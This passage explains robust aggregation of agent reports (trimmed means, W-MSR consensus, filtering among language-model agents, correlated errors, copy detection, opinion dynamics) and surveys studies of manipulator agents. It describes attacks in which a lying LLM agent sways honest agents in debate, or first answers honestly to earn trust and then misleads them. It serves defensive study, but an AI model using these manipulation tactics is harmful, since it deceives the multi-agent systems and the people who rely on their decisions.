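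In the first half of the proof, Guo and Kong construct a case that no rule can handle well. For the seven agents, if the machine is faulty, there is a 2/3 chance that all five honest agents report a fault and a 1/3 chance that only two do, while the manipulators vote "not faulty". If the machine is sound, there is a 2/3 chance that no honest agent reports a fault and a 1/3 chance that three do, while the manipulators vote "faulty". Either way, the decision maker sees five "faulty" votes or two. Five votes mean a fault with probability only 2/3, so every rule has an expected error of at least 1/3. The ideal forecaster sees five or two honest votes for a fault if the machine is faulty and none or three if it is sound, so it is never wrong.

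The other half shows that the truncated mean never does worse than this. The truncated mean rises in equal steps between two and five votes, so its expected error depends on the average number of honest agents who are right, not on how their mistakes cluster. The honest agents' known accuracy determines that average.

If honest agents are wrong with probability e on average and the share of manipulators is γ, the regret is

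e × (1 − γ) / (1 − 2γ).

With e = 0.2, this is 0.20 without manipulators, 0.225 when they make up 10% of the group, 0.27 at 20% and 0.35 at 30%. At 37.5% it reaches 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and beyond that the best rule ignores the reports. This is the same critical share as in the previous section for liars among agents who are right 80% of the time. The size of the group doesn't matter. Because the honest agents may all be repeating the same mistakes, 200 manipulators among 700 agents do as much harm as two among seven.

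If the decision maker has to answer yes or no, the rule with the best guarantee is to follow one of the surviving reports, chosen at random. Its worst-case error for the seven agents is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for a majority vote. The same idea works with more than two options. In Guo and Kong's example, ten experts report "low", five "medium" and two "high", and three may be manipulators. Removing three reports of each kind leaves seven, two and none, so the decision is "low" with probability 7/9 and "medium" with probability 2/9.

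### Squared loss, a test and some bad news

Squared loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so the best rule is more cautious. For the seven agents, it gives a probability of 1/3 for two or fewer "faulty" votes, 0.44 for three, 0.56 for four, and 2/3 for five or more. The rule also requires the prior and the honest agents' error rates. Guo and Kong prove that without any of these, the decision maker can do no better than always answering one half. Even with them, the worst-case loss in this example is 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering one half.

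Guo and Kong tested this rule on 100 image classifiers, each trained on a different random sample of the CIFAR-10 image collection to decide whether a picture showed a particular object, such as a cat. They then added manipulators, some of which always contradicted the honest majority while others answered at random. Against the contradicting manipulators, the rule had the lowest squared loss, with majority voting close behind, while plain averaging got much worse as manipulators joined. Against a few random manipulators, averaging did better because the rule was too cautious. The randomised truncated rule and majority voting were both right about 96% of the time. That is less impressive if only one picture in ten showed the object, as in the full collection, because always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time.

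The guarantee fails when experts can report probabilities and some know far more than others. Suppose one expert knows the answer and reports 1, everyone else honestly reports 0.5, and a single manipulator reports 0. If the truth were the opposite, the expert would report 0 and the manipulator could report 1. The decision maker would see the same set of reports either way, and so learns nothing from them. Guo and Kong prove that in this setting one manipulator is enough to make "one half" the best answer to a yes-or-no question, however many honest experts there are. With m options, it takes m − 1 manipulators. More generally, a group is easy to attack when a few experts could greatly change an ideal forecast.

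The truncated mean does no better here, because it discards the one informed report along with the false one. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) makes the same point about groups of language models that work from different documents, where an honest specialist can be an outlier because it had information the others lacked.

### Agreement without a centre

In a network without a decision maker, each agent has to combine its neighbours' reports with its own. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a rule for this called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). Each agent starts with a number and allows for up to F manipulators among its neighbours. In every round it

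1. collects its neighbours' current values;
2. drops the F highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F, and does the same with the lowest of those below;
3. replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and the remaining ones.

Suppose F is 1 and an agent that measures 20°C receives 14, 19, 20.5, 21 and 35 from its neighbours. It drops 14 and 35, then averages the remaining three values and its own with equal weights, which gives 20.1. It never drops its own value because that is the only one it knows comes from an honest agent.

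If the network has enough of the right links, the honest agents converge on one number within the range of their starting values. A manipulator can still choose where in that range they end up by repeating a fixed value until the others converge on it. The guarantee is therefore useful when honest measurements are close together, but nearly useless for yes-or-no reports, because every possible result is in range once one honest agent starts at 0 and another at 1. Five honest agents who are each right 80% of the time would split this way on 67% of questions.

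A network with many links can still fail to reach agreement. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to every other member of its group and to one partner in the other group, so an attacker would have to remove four agents to cut the network in two. But if one group starts at 10, the other starts at 20, and F is 1, each agent receives only one value from outside its group and drops it as extreme. All the agents therefore keep their starting values, even though none of them is manipulating its reports.

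Whether the network reaches agreement depends on its *robustness*. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The network of eight is only 1-robust. Adding one link between an agent in one group and a second agent in the other makes it 2-robust, because each of those two agents now receives two outside values and keeps one. The network then reaches agreement even with one manipulator, provided the manipulator sends everyone the same value. If the manipulator is the agent with the extra link and can send different values, it can keep sending 10 to its own group and 20 to the other, and the two groups do not reach agreement.

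LeBlanc and colleagues prove that (2F + 1)-robustness is enough when no honest agent has more than F manipulators among its neighbours. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, checked the rule's convergence conditions with the Coq proof assistant. Weaker conditions suffice when every agent can hear every other. A group of seven such agents can tolerate three manipulators if each sends everyone the same value, but only two if they send different values to different agents. The second limit matches the two-thirds requirement for Lamport and colleagues' generals.

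Zhang and colleagues show that checking whether a given network is r-robust is coNP-complete for r of 2 or more, so no known method is fast for every large network. Building a robust network from the start is easier. For F = 1, the designer can link five agents to one another and then connect each new agent to at least three existing ones.

### Filtering among language models

W-MSR sorts numbers, but language models exchange written answers. Self-Anchored Consensus, a method by Lee and colleagues, adapts the rule by having each agent score its neighbours' answers itself and sort the scores. Agents drop only the lowest-scoring answers, since a high score is no reason for suspicion. The method needs only an (F + 1)-robust network, which ensures that every agent has at least one answer left after filtering and that information from at least one agent can still reach all the others. Lee and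 colleagues also prove that no surviving answer scores below the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee doesn't help if the receiving model scores a wrong answer above the right one.

They also ran harder tests than the ones described earlier. The next table gives the results for seven fully connected agents after six rounds. It includes CP-WBFT, which relies on the senders' own confidence, for comparison. There were three manipulators among the seven agents in the last row and one in each of the other rows.

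| Questions | Strong honest agents, before → after | Honest majority right | Same, with CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68% → 72% | 74.6% | 47.2% |
| Five common-sense benchmarks | 53% → 56% | 56.3% | 38.2% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 74% → 67% | 76.7% | 0% |
| HMMT-25 (competition maths) | 100% → 93% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The choice of network hardly mattered. On MATH-500, the honest majority was right 72.6% to 74.6% of the time in all three networks tested.

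In the last row, the four honest agents ran GPT-5.6-sol and answered every question correctly before they communicated. A plain vote on the seven agents' first answers would have been correct every time, four to three, so six rounds of filtering and discussion lowered accuracy by seven points. Lee and colleagues do not report that comparison. The manipulators were also easy to filter out, because they replayed a weak model's answers to unrelated questions. With seven agents, the method needs 91 model calls per question, while a vote needs seven.

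*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system that has no leader and separates answering from judging. In many blockchain systems, a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it, so a series of malicious leaders can delay the decision, and a mediocre proposal can win. In DecentLLMs, workers answer independently, and evaluators score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The evaluators share their scores, and each combines them with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score lists. The answer with the highest combined score wins. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) also uses robust averages to limit the influence of malicious evaluators.

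DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal and 50 for a majority vote. But Jo and Park simulated these two votes by assuming that the leader's answer ranked about a third or halfway down the list, so the results compare the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision however many agents were malicious, while the worst-case time for leader-based systems rose steadily with the number of malicious agents.

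They also added dishonest evaluators to eight honest ones on one example question. The system chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators but chose the manipulator's answer with seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. An ordinary median of the total scores would still have ranked the best answer above the manipulator's. Seven dishonest scores of zero would lower the best answer's median only to its lowest honest score, 66 out of 100, and seven dishonest scores of 100 would raise the median for the manipulator's answer only to its highest honest score, 39. The geometric median probably failed because the seven dishonest lists were identical and pulled it toward a single point, while the honest ones were scattered.

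Ordinary code should do this arithmetic. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of language models to settle on one of their starting numbers by discussion. Without any manipulators, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds. For the larger of the two models, merely mentioning possible manipulators in the prompt lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Real manipulators mostly prevented agreement and rarely produced a false one. Both models were small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so current models may do better.

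### Trimming or trust weighting

Trimming needs no history, so it works on the first question and treats a newcomer like everyone else. A manipulator gains nothing by building up a good record first. The price is that the decision maker also ignores what it could know about the agents' accuracy. Shapley and Grofman's five voters, two of them right 90% of the time and three 60%, show how much that matters. For a yes-or-no decision, trimming comes down to an equal vote:

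| | Log-odds weights | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| One of the two best always lies | 58.3% | 60.5% |
| Both of the best always lie | 0% | 21.6% |

Weighting gains five points when every agent is honest and loses only two when one trusted agent becomes dishonest. If both trusted agents become dishonest, weighting fails completely, though equal votes are then also worse than a coin toss. Trimming is therefore most attractive when the agents are about equally good, or when an attacker would target the most trusted ones first.

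Trimming also depends on the limit k. If three of seven agents report an absurdly low number and the decision maker drops only two reports at each end (k = 2), the third low report stays in the average and can pull it down by any amount. Setting k to three fixes that, but leaves only one of the seven reports, the median. Once manipulators are the majority, they can choose even the median, and only outside evidence such as the wireless signal can help.

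## Copies, collusion and discussion before reporting

Most of the calculations so far have treated the agents' errors as independent. But agents may share a sensor, a language model, an owner or a plan, and several matching reports may then provide little more information than one. If the agents talk before they report, a manipulator can also change what the honest agents report.

### The effective number of reports

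Survey statisticians have a formula for overlapping evidence. If n reports each have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation c, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. An average of m independent reports has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of reports*,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

Seven agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 7/4 = 1.75 independent agents. As the number of agents n grows, the effective number approaches 1/c, where c is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand agents still count as fewer than two independent ones.

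A decision maker can apply the formula by multiplying every log-odds weight by m/n, which is 0.25 here. If seven agents who are each right 80% of the time all report a fault, the odds of a fault are then about 11 to 1 (92%), compared with 16,384 to 1 without the scaling.

This is only an approximation, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often the whole group is wrong together. In the last two rows of this table, all seven agents are honest, each is right 80% of the time, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5:

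| How the agents' errors arise | Majority right | All seven wrong | A unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 96.7% | 0.001% | 99.99% |
| On half the questions, all seven repeat one shared reading | 88.3% | 10.0% | 83.5% |
| On every question, each agent has a 71% chance of repeating a shared reading | 81.1% | 3.1% | 94.4% |

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that this is a general problem by proving that groups with the same individual accuracies and the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often everyone is wrong at once. That rate also sets an upper limit on the accuracy of voting, since a vote can't pick an answer that nobody gave.

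### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

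The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent voters of the same quality was right about 94% of the time. Weighting the models by accuracy, or estimating their reliability with Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels across four datasets. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

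Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But when Kohli kept only the questions on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth just 2.67 votes.

Other measurements point the same way:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.
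- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, three forecasts are worth 1.18.
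- Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The count is small, and a mistake in the answer key would look just like a shared error.

Using models from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies.

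Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. If two agents wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In tests with classifiers that read the internal activity of 15 models, the correlation between two agents' errors, c, averaged 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them for one kind of classifier. If two agents each accept 20% of false claims, reducing c from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers their rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both agents' error rates while leaving c at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2%. In the measured data, mixing families lowered shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A more accurate agent is therefore often a better addition than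 one from a different family.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check for shared errors that doesn't require known answers. The decision maker asks two agents, separately, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both agents accept both claims, they share an error. The check gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it misses agents that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as a competent manipulator would.

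### Four causes and their remedies

The effective number shows how much evidence the decision maker has lost, but not why. The remedy depends on the cause:

| Why reports match | Remedy | What the decision maker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Average the opinions instead of adding up their evidence | Where each report came from |
| A shared underlying model | Cap the group's total weight | Which model each agent runs on |
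| Sybil identities | Check identities and give each party one vote | Who controls each agent |
| Collusion | Look for copied errors | The right answers to some past questions |

Averaging fusion is enough when agents read the same sensor, but reports often share only part of their data. *Trust and Independence Aware Decision Fusion in Distributed Networks* (Wang, Cho and colleagues, 2013) attaches a history to each report that lists every node that produced or altered it. The decision maker first discounts the report for trust, then multiplies the remaining belief by the report's independence, which is the share of its history that doesn't overlap with that of the most similar report already received. If two reports each passed through four nodes and have three of those nodes in common, the later report keeps a quarter of its remaining belief.

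In a simulation of 100 moving nodes, 5 to 25 were attackers that all promoted the same wrong answer. Using both trust and independence gave more correct decisions than using trust alone, and the advantage grew with the number of attackers. Without the independence step, the decision maker's confidence eventually rose as attackers were added, even as its decisions got worse. The method assumes that nodes can withhold parts of a history but not forge them. It can't detect colluders that each send a separate report, because their histories don't overlap.

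**A shared model.** Suppose four of the seven agents run on one language model, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the other three agents are independent. The four count as 4/2.5 = 1.6 agents, so the decision maker should cap their combined weight at 2.22 instead of 5.55. The three independent agents, with a total weight of 4.16, can then outvote them. MiniRep has such a cap and relies on a registry to show which agents share a model. However, a manipulator that can register several agents under the same model as some honest ones can take up part of the capped weight and so reduce the honest agents' influence.

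**Sybil identities.** Suppose one liar joins five honest agents under several names, and a coin toss breaks ties. The majority is right 84.0% of the time if the liar uses one name, 73.7% with two, 32.8% with four, and never with six. If the decision maker gives each party one vote, accuracy stays at 84.0% however many names the liar uses. This requires a way to link the names, such as the wireless fingerprints described earlier or a registry that verifies owners. Giving newcomers no weight until they have a record also helps, because the attacker then has to build a reputation for every name.

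**Collusion.** Colluders may have separate owners, models and sensors, so the decision maker has to look for evidence in their answers.

### Detecting copied errors

Shared mistakes suggest copying more strongly than shared correct answers do, because two accurate agents will often give the same right answers without any contact. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) made this point about websites that copy from one another. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes how to use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of copying from such evidence.

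The strength of the evidence depends on how many wrong answers are available. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), a question has 50 possible wrong answers and both sources are usually wrong. Even so, one shared false answer multiplies the odds of copying by 49. For agents that are right 80% of the time, and a copier that copies 80% of its answers, the same calculation multiplies the odds as follows:

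| The two agents give | Yes-or-no question | Question with 50 possible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | × 4.2 | × 200 |
| Different answers | × 0.2 | × 0.2 |

Open questions are therefore much better than yes-or-no questions for exposing copies.

A decision maker can reduce the vote of a source it suspects of copying. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes a method that multiplies a source's vote by 1 − (copying rate × probability of dependence) for each source ranked ahead of it. With a copying rate of 0.8 and a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.28, so four agents that all copy one another have 1 + 0.28 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 1.38 votes between them.

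The decision maker can detect copying from shared mistakes, but needs to know which answers are copied to judge which are wrong. The usual solution is to alternate between estimating which answers are wrong and which are copied, which can fail when colluders control the initial majority. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method works poorly when agents copy from a good source, since they then share few mistakes. Chains of copying and several agents copying from one source also make detection harder.

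Language models that choose the same wrong option 87% of the time would look like copiers even if they had never exchanged a word. This hardly matters for fusion, because a repeated error is redundant evidence whatever its cause, but it would be unfair to exclude such agents as colluders. Real colluders can also hide by disagreeing on questions they don't care about. On yes-or-no questions, one disagreement more than cancels the suspicion from one shared error. Colluders find it harder to prepare for questions they don't expect, and the traffic broker used such questions to catch the two colluding vehicles.

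### When agents talk before they report

All these remedies act on reports after they arrive. If the agents have already discussed the question, removing a manipulator's vote may come too late, because its influence remains in the honest agents' votes. The AI doctor that gave in to four colluding assistants is an example.

The *Friedkin-Johnsen model*, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed for human groups, describes how opinions change in a discussion. In every round, each agent mixes its first view with the views around it:

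next view = g × first view + (1 − g) × weighted average of current views.

The number g is the agent's stubbornness, and the weights in the average show how much the agent listens to each neighbour. The average can also include the agent's own current view.

Suppose A and B each start with a 0.8 probability that the machine is faulty. M, a manipulator, reports 0 in every round and never moves. A and B give equal weight to the other two agents' current views and none to their own. Since A and B always hold the same view v, the next one is 0.8g + (1 − g)v/2:

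| Stubbornness of A and B | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

With a stubbornness of 0.25, both honest agents end up reporting "not faulty". If the decision maker then discards M, it is left with two wrong reports, whereas it would have had two right ones if it had recorded the honest agents' first views.

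Listening less to M helps only if the honest agents also hold on to their first views. If A and B reduce M's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 and give the rest to each other, their final view rises from 0.32 to 0.62 when g is 0.25. When g is zero, any weight they give M still brings them to 0, only more slowly, because M is the only agent that never changes its view.

### One stubborn agent among language models

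*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tested whether language models behave like this. Groups of four, six or eight agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and reported a probability for each option after every round. One agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer. Depending on the language model and the task, the equation explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' views. When fitted only to the first seven rounds, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. Those last rounds are relatively easy to predict, though, because opinions have usually settled by then.

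The attacker's position strongly affected how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The experiment measured this on questions that they all got right when no attacker was present. In groups of six, honest agents switched 65% of the time when the attacker was the hub through which all messages passed, 33% when everyone could talk to everyone, and 24% when the attacker was connected only to an honest hub. An attacker therefore does the most damage by compromising an orchestrator that relays every message.

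The proposed defence attaches a trust weight to each message and tells agents to rely mainly on those weights. In the simplest version, the weights come from the ten warm-up questions described earlier and then stay fixed. An attacker that knows this can answer the warm-up questions honestly. A more flexible version also updates trust on a random 20% of later questions. The attack succeeded at these rates:

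| Language model | No defence | Fixed weights, attacker always lies | Fixed weights, attacker honest in warm-up | Updated weights, attacker honest in warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed weights worked well against an attacker that always lied, but they were much worse than no defence against one that first earned trust. GPT-OSS 120B resisted this attacker 91% of the time with no defence, but only 5% of the time when the system labelled the attacker as trusted. Updating the weights removed most of this harm, yet three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. Systems should therefore use trust labels to limit how much attention a distrusted agent gets, not to make agents follow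 a trusted one.

The other protections are adding honest agents and making agents more stubborn. However, extra agents need more computing, and stubborn agents may also reject good arguments.

In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who knows only one member of a group. Manipulating that agent was often enough to change the joint decision. In one set of two-agent tests, the attack succeeded 99% of the time when the partner was a copy of the same model, and between 8% and 97% of the time when it was a different model. With one manipulated agent, the success rate fell as the group grew, in tests with up to 101 agents. But when the share of manipulated agents stayed constant, the effect could become stronger in larger groups. The defences they tried, such as asking each agent to check its answer before the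 debate, helped only partly. Most of the models were small and are now old, so the success rates may not apply to current ones.

### Private answers or discussion

The safest remedy is to collect every agent's first answer privately, before any discussion, and combine those answers. This can reduce accuracy if discussion would have improved the answers.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with a plain vote on five agents' first answers across seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, one agent alone was right 72.1% of the time, the best form of debate 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. The vote's lead over debate came from a simple arithmetic test, and the two were level on the other six benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote led by 72.4% to 69.9%.

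They also prove that debate leaves the average agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. The proof assumes that agents count each other's answers as votes, so it doesn't cover agents that can recognise a good argument.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested whether arguments change minds. Three copies of a model either debated a question or reconsidered it alone for the same number of rounds. Debate improved accuracy over a vote on the first answers by about one percentage point with two of the three models, and by less with the third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after reconsidering alone. In longer debates, the three agents together were worth little more than one independent opinion.

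Many agents changed their answers before reasoning through the question again. Of the answers that Qwen3.5-9B changed during debate, 65% were already settled after it had read the other messages but before it wrote any reasoning of its own. When it reconsidered alone, the figure was 22%.

Discussion has done better elsewhere. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models that exchanged feedback once on questions about social norms did better than one model answering alone in 19 of 21 settings, by 7.05% on average. This comparison did not include a vote.

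In the seven-agent example, a decision maker that collects first answers and discards the two liars is right 94.2% of the time. If the agents talk first, the liars might persuade 33% of the honest agents who were right to switch to a wrong answer, as the single attacker did in the fully connected groups. Each honest agent would then be right 53.6% of the time. If they switch independently, discarding the liars after the discussion gives a correct decision only 56.7% of the time. If discussion raises accuracy by one percentage point when everyone is honest and lowers it by 37.5 points under attack, it is worthwhile only when the chance of attack is below about 3%.

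A reasonable compromise is to record the agents' first answers, fuse them, and open a discussion only when they are closely divided. The decision maker can then compare each agent's answers from before and after the discussion. If several agents move towards one speaker without giving a new reason, the decision maker should either keep their first answers or count their later answers as little more than one report.

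Private answers stay private only if the agents are separate, so the decision maker also has to make sure they have no other way to communicate.

Discussion is hardest to give up when each agent holds different information, because a vote can't combine a symptom that only one specialist has seen with a test result that only another has read. The agents can share their evidence but not their conclusions, and then answer privately. A manipulator can still invent evidence, but the others can check a quoted test result more easily than a confident opinion.
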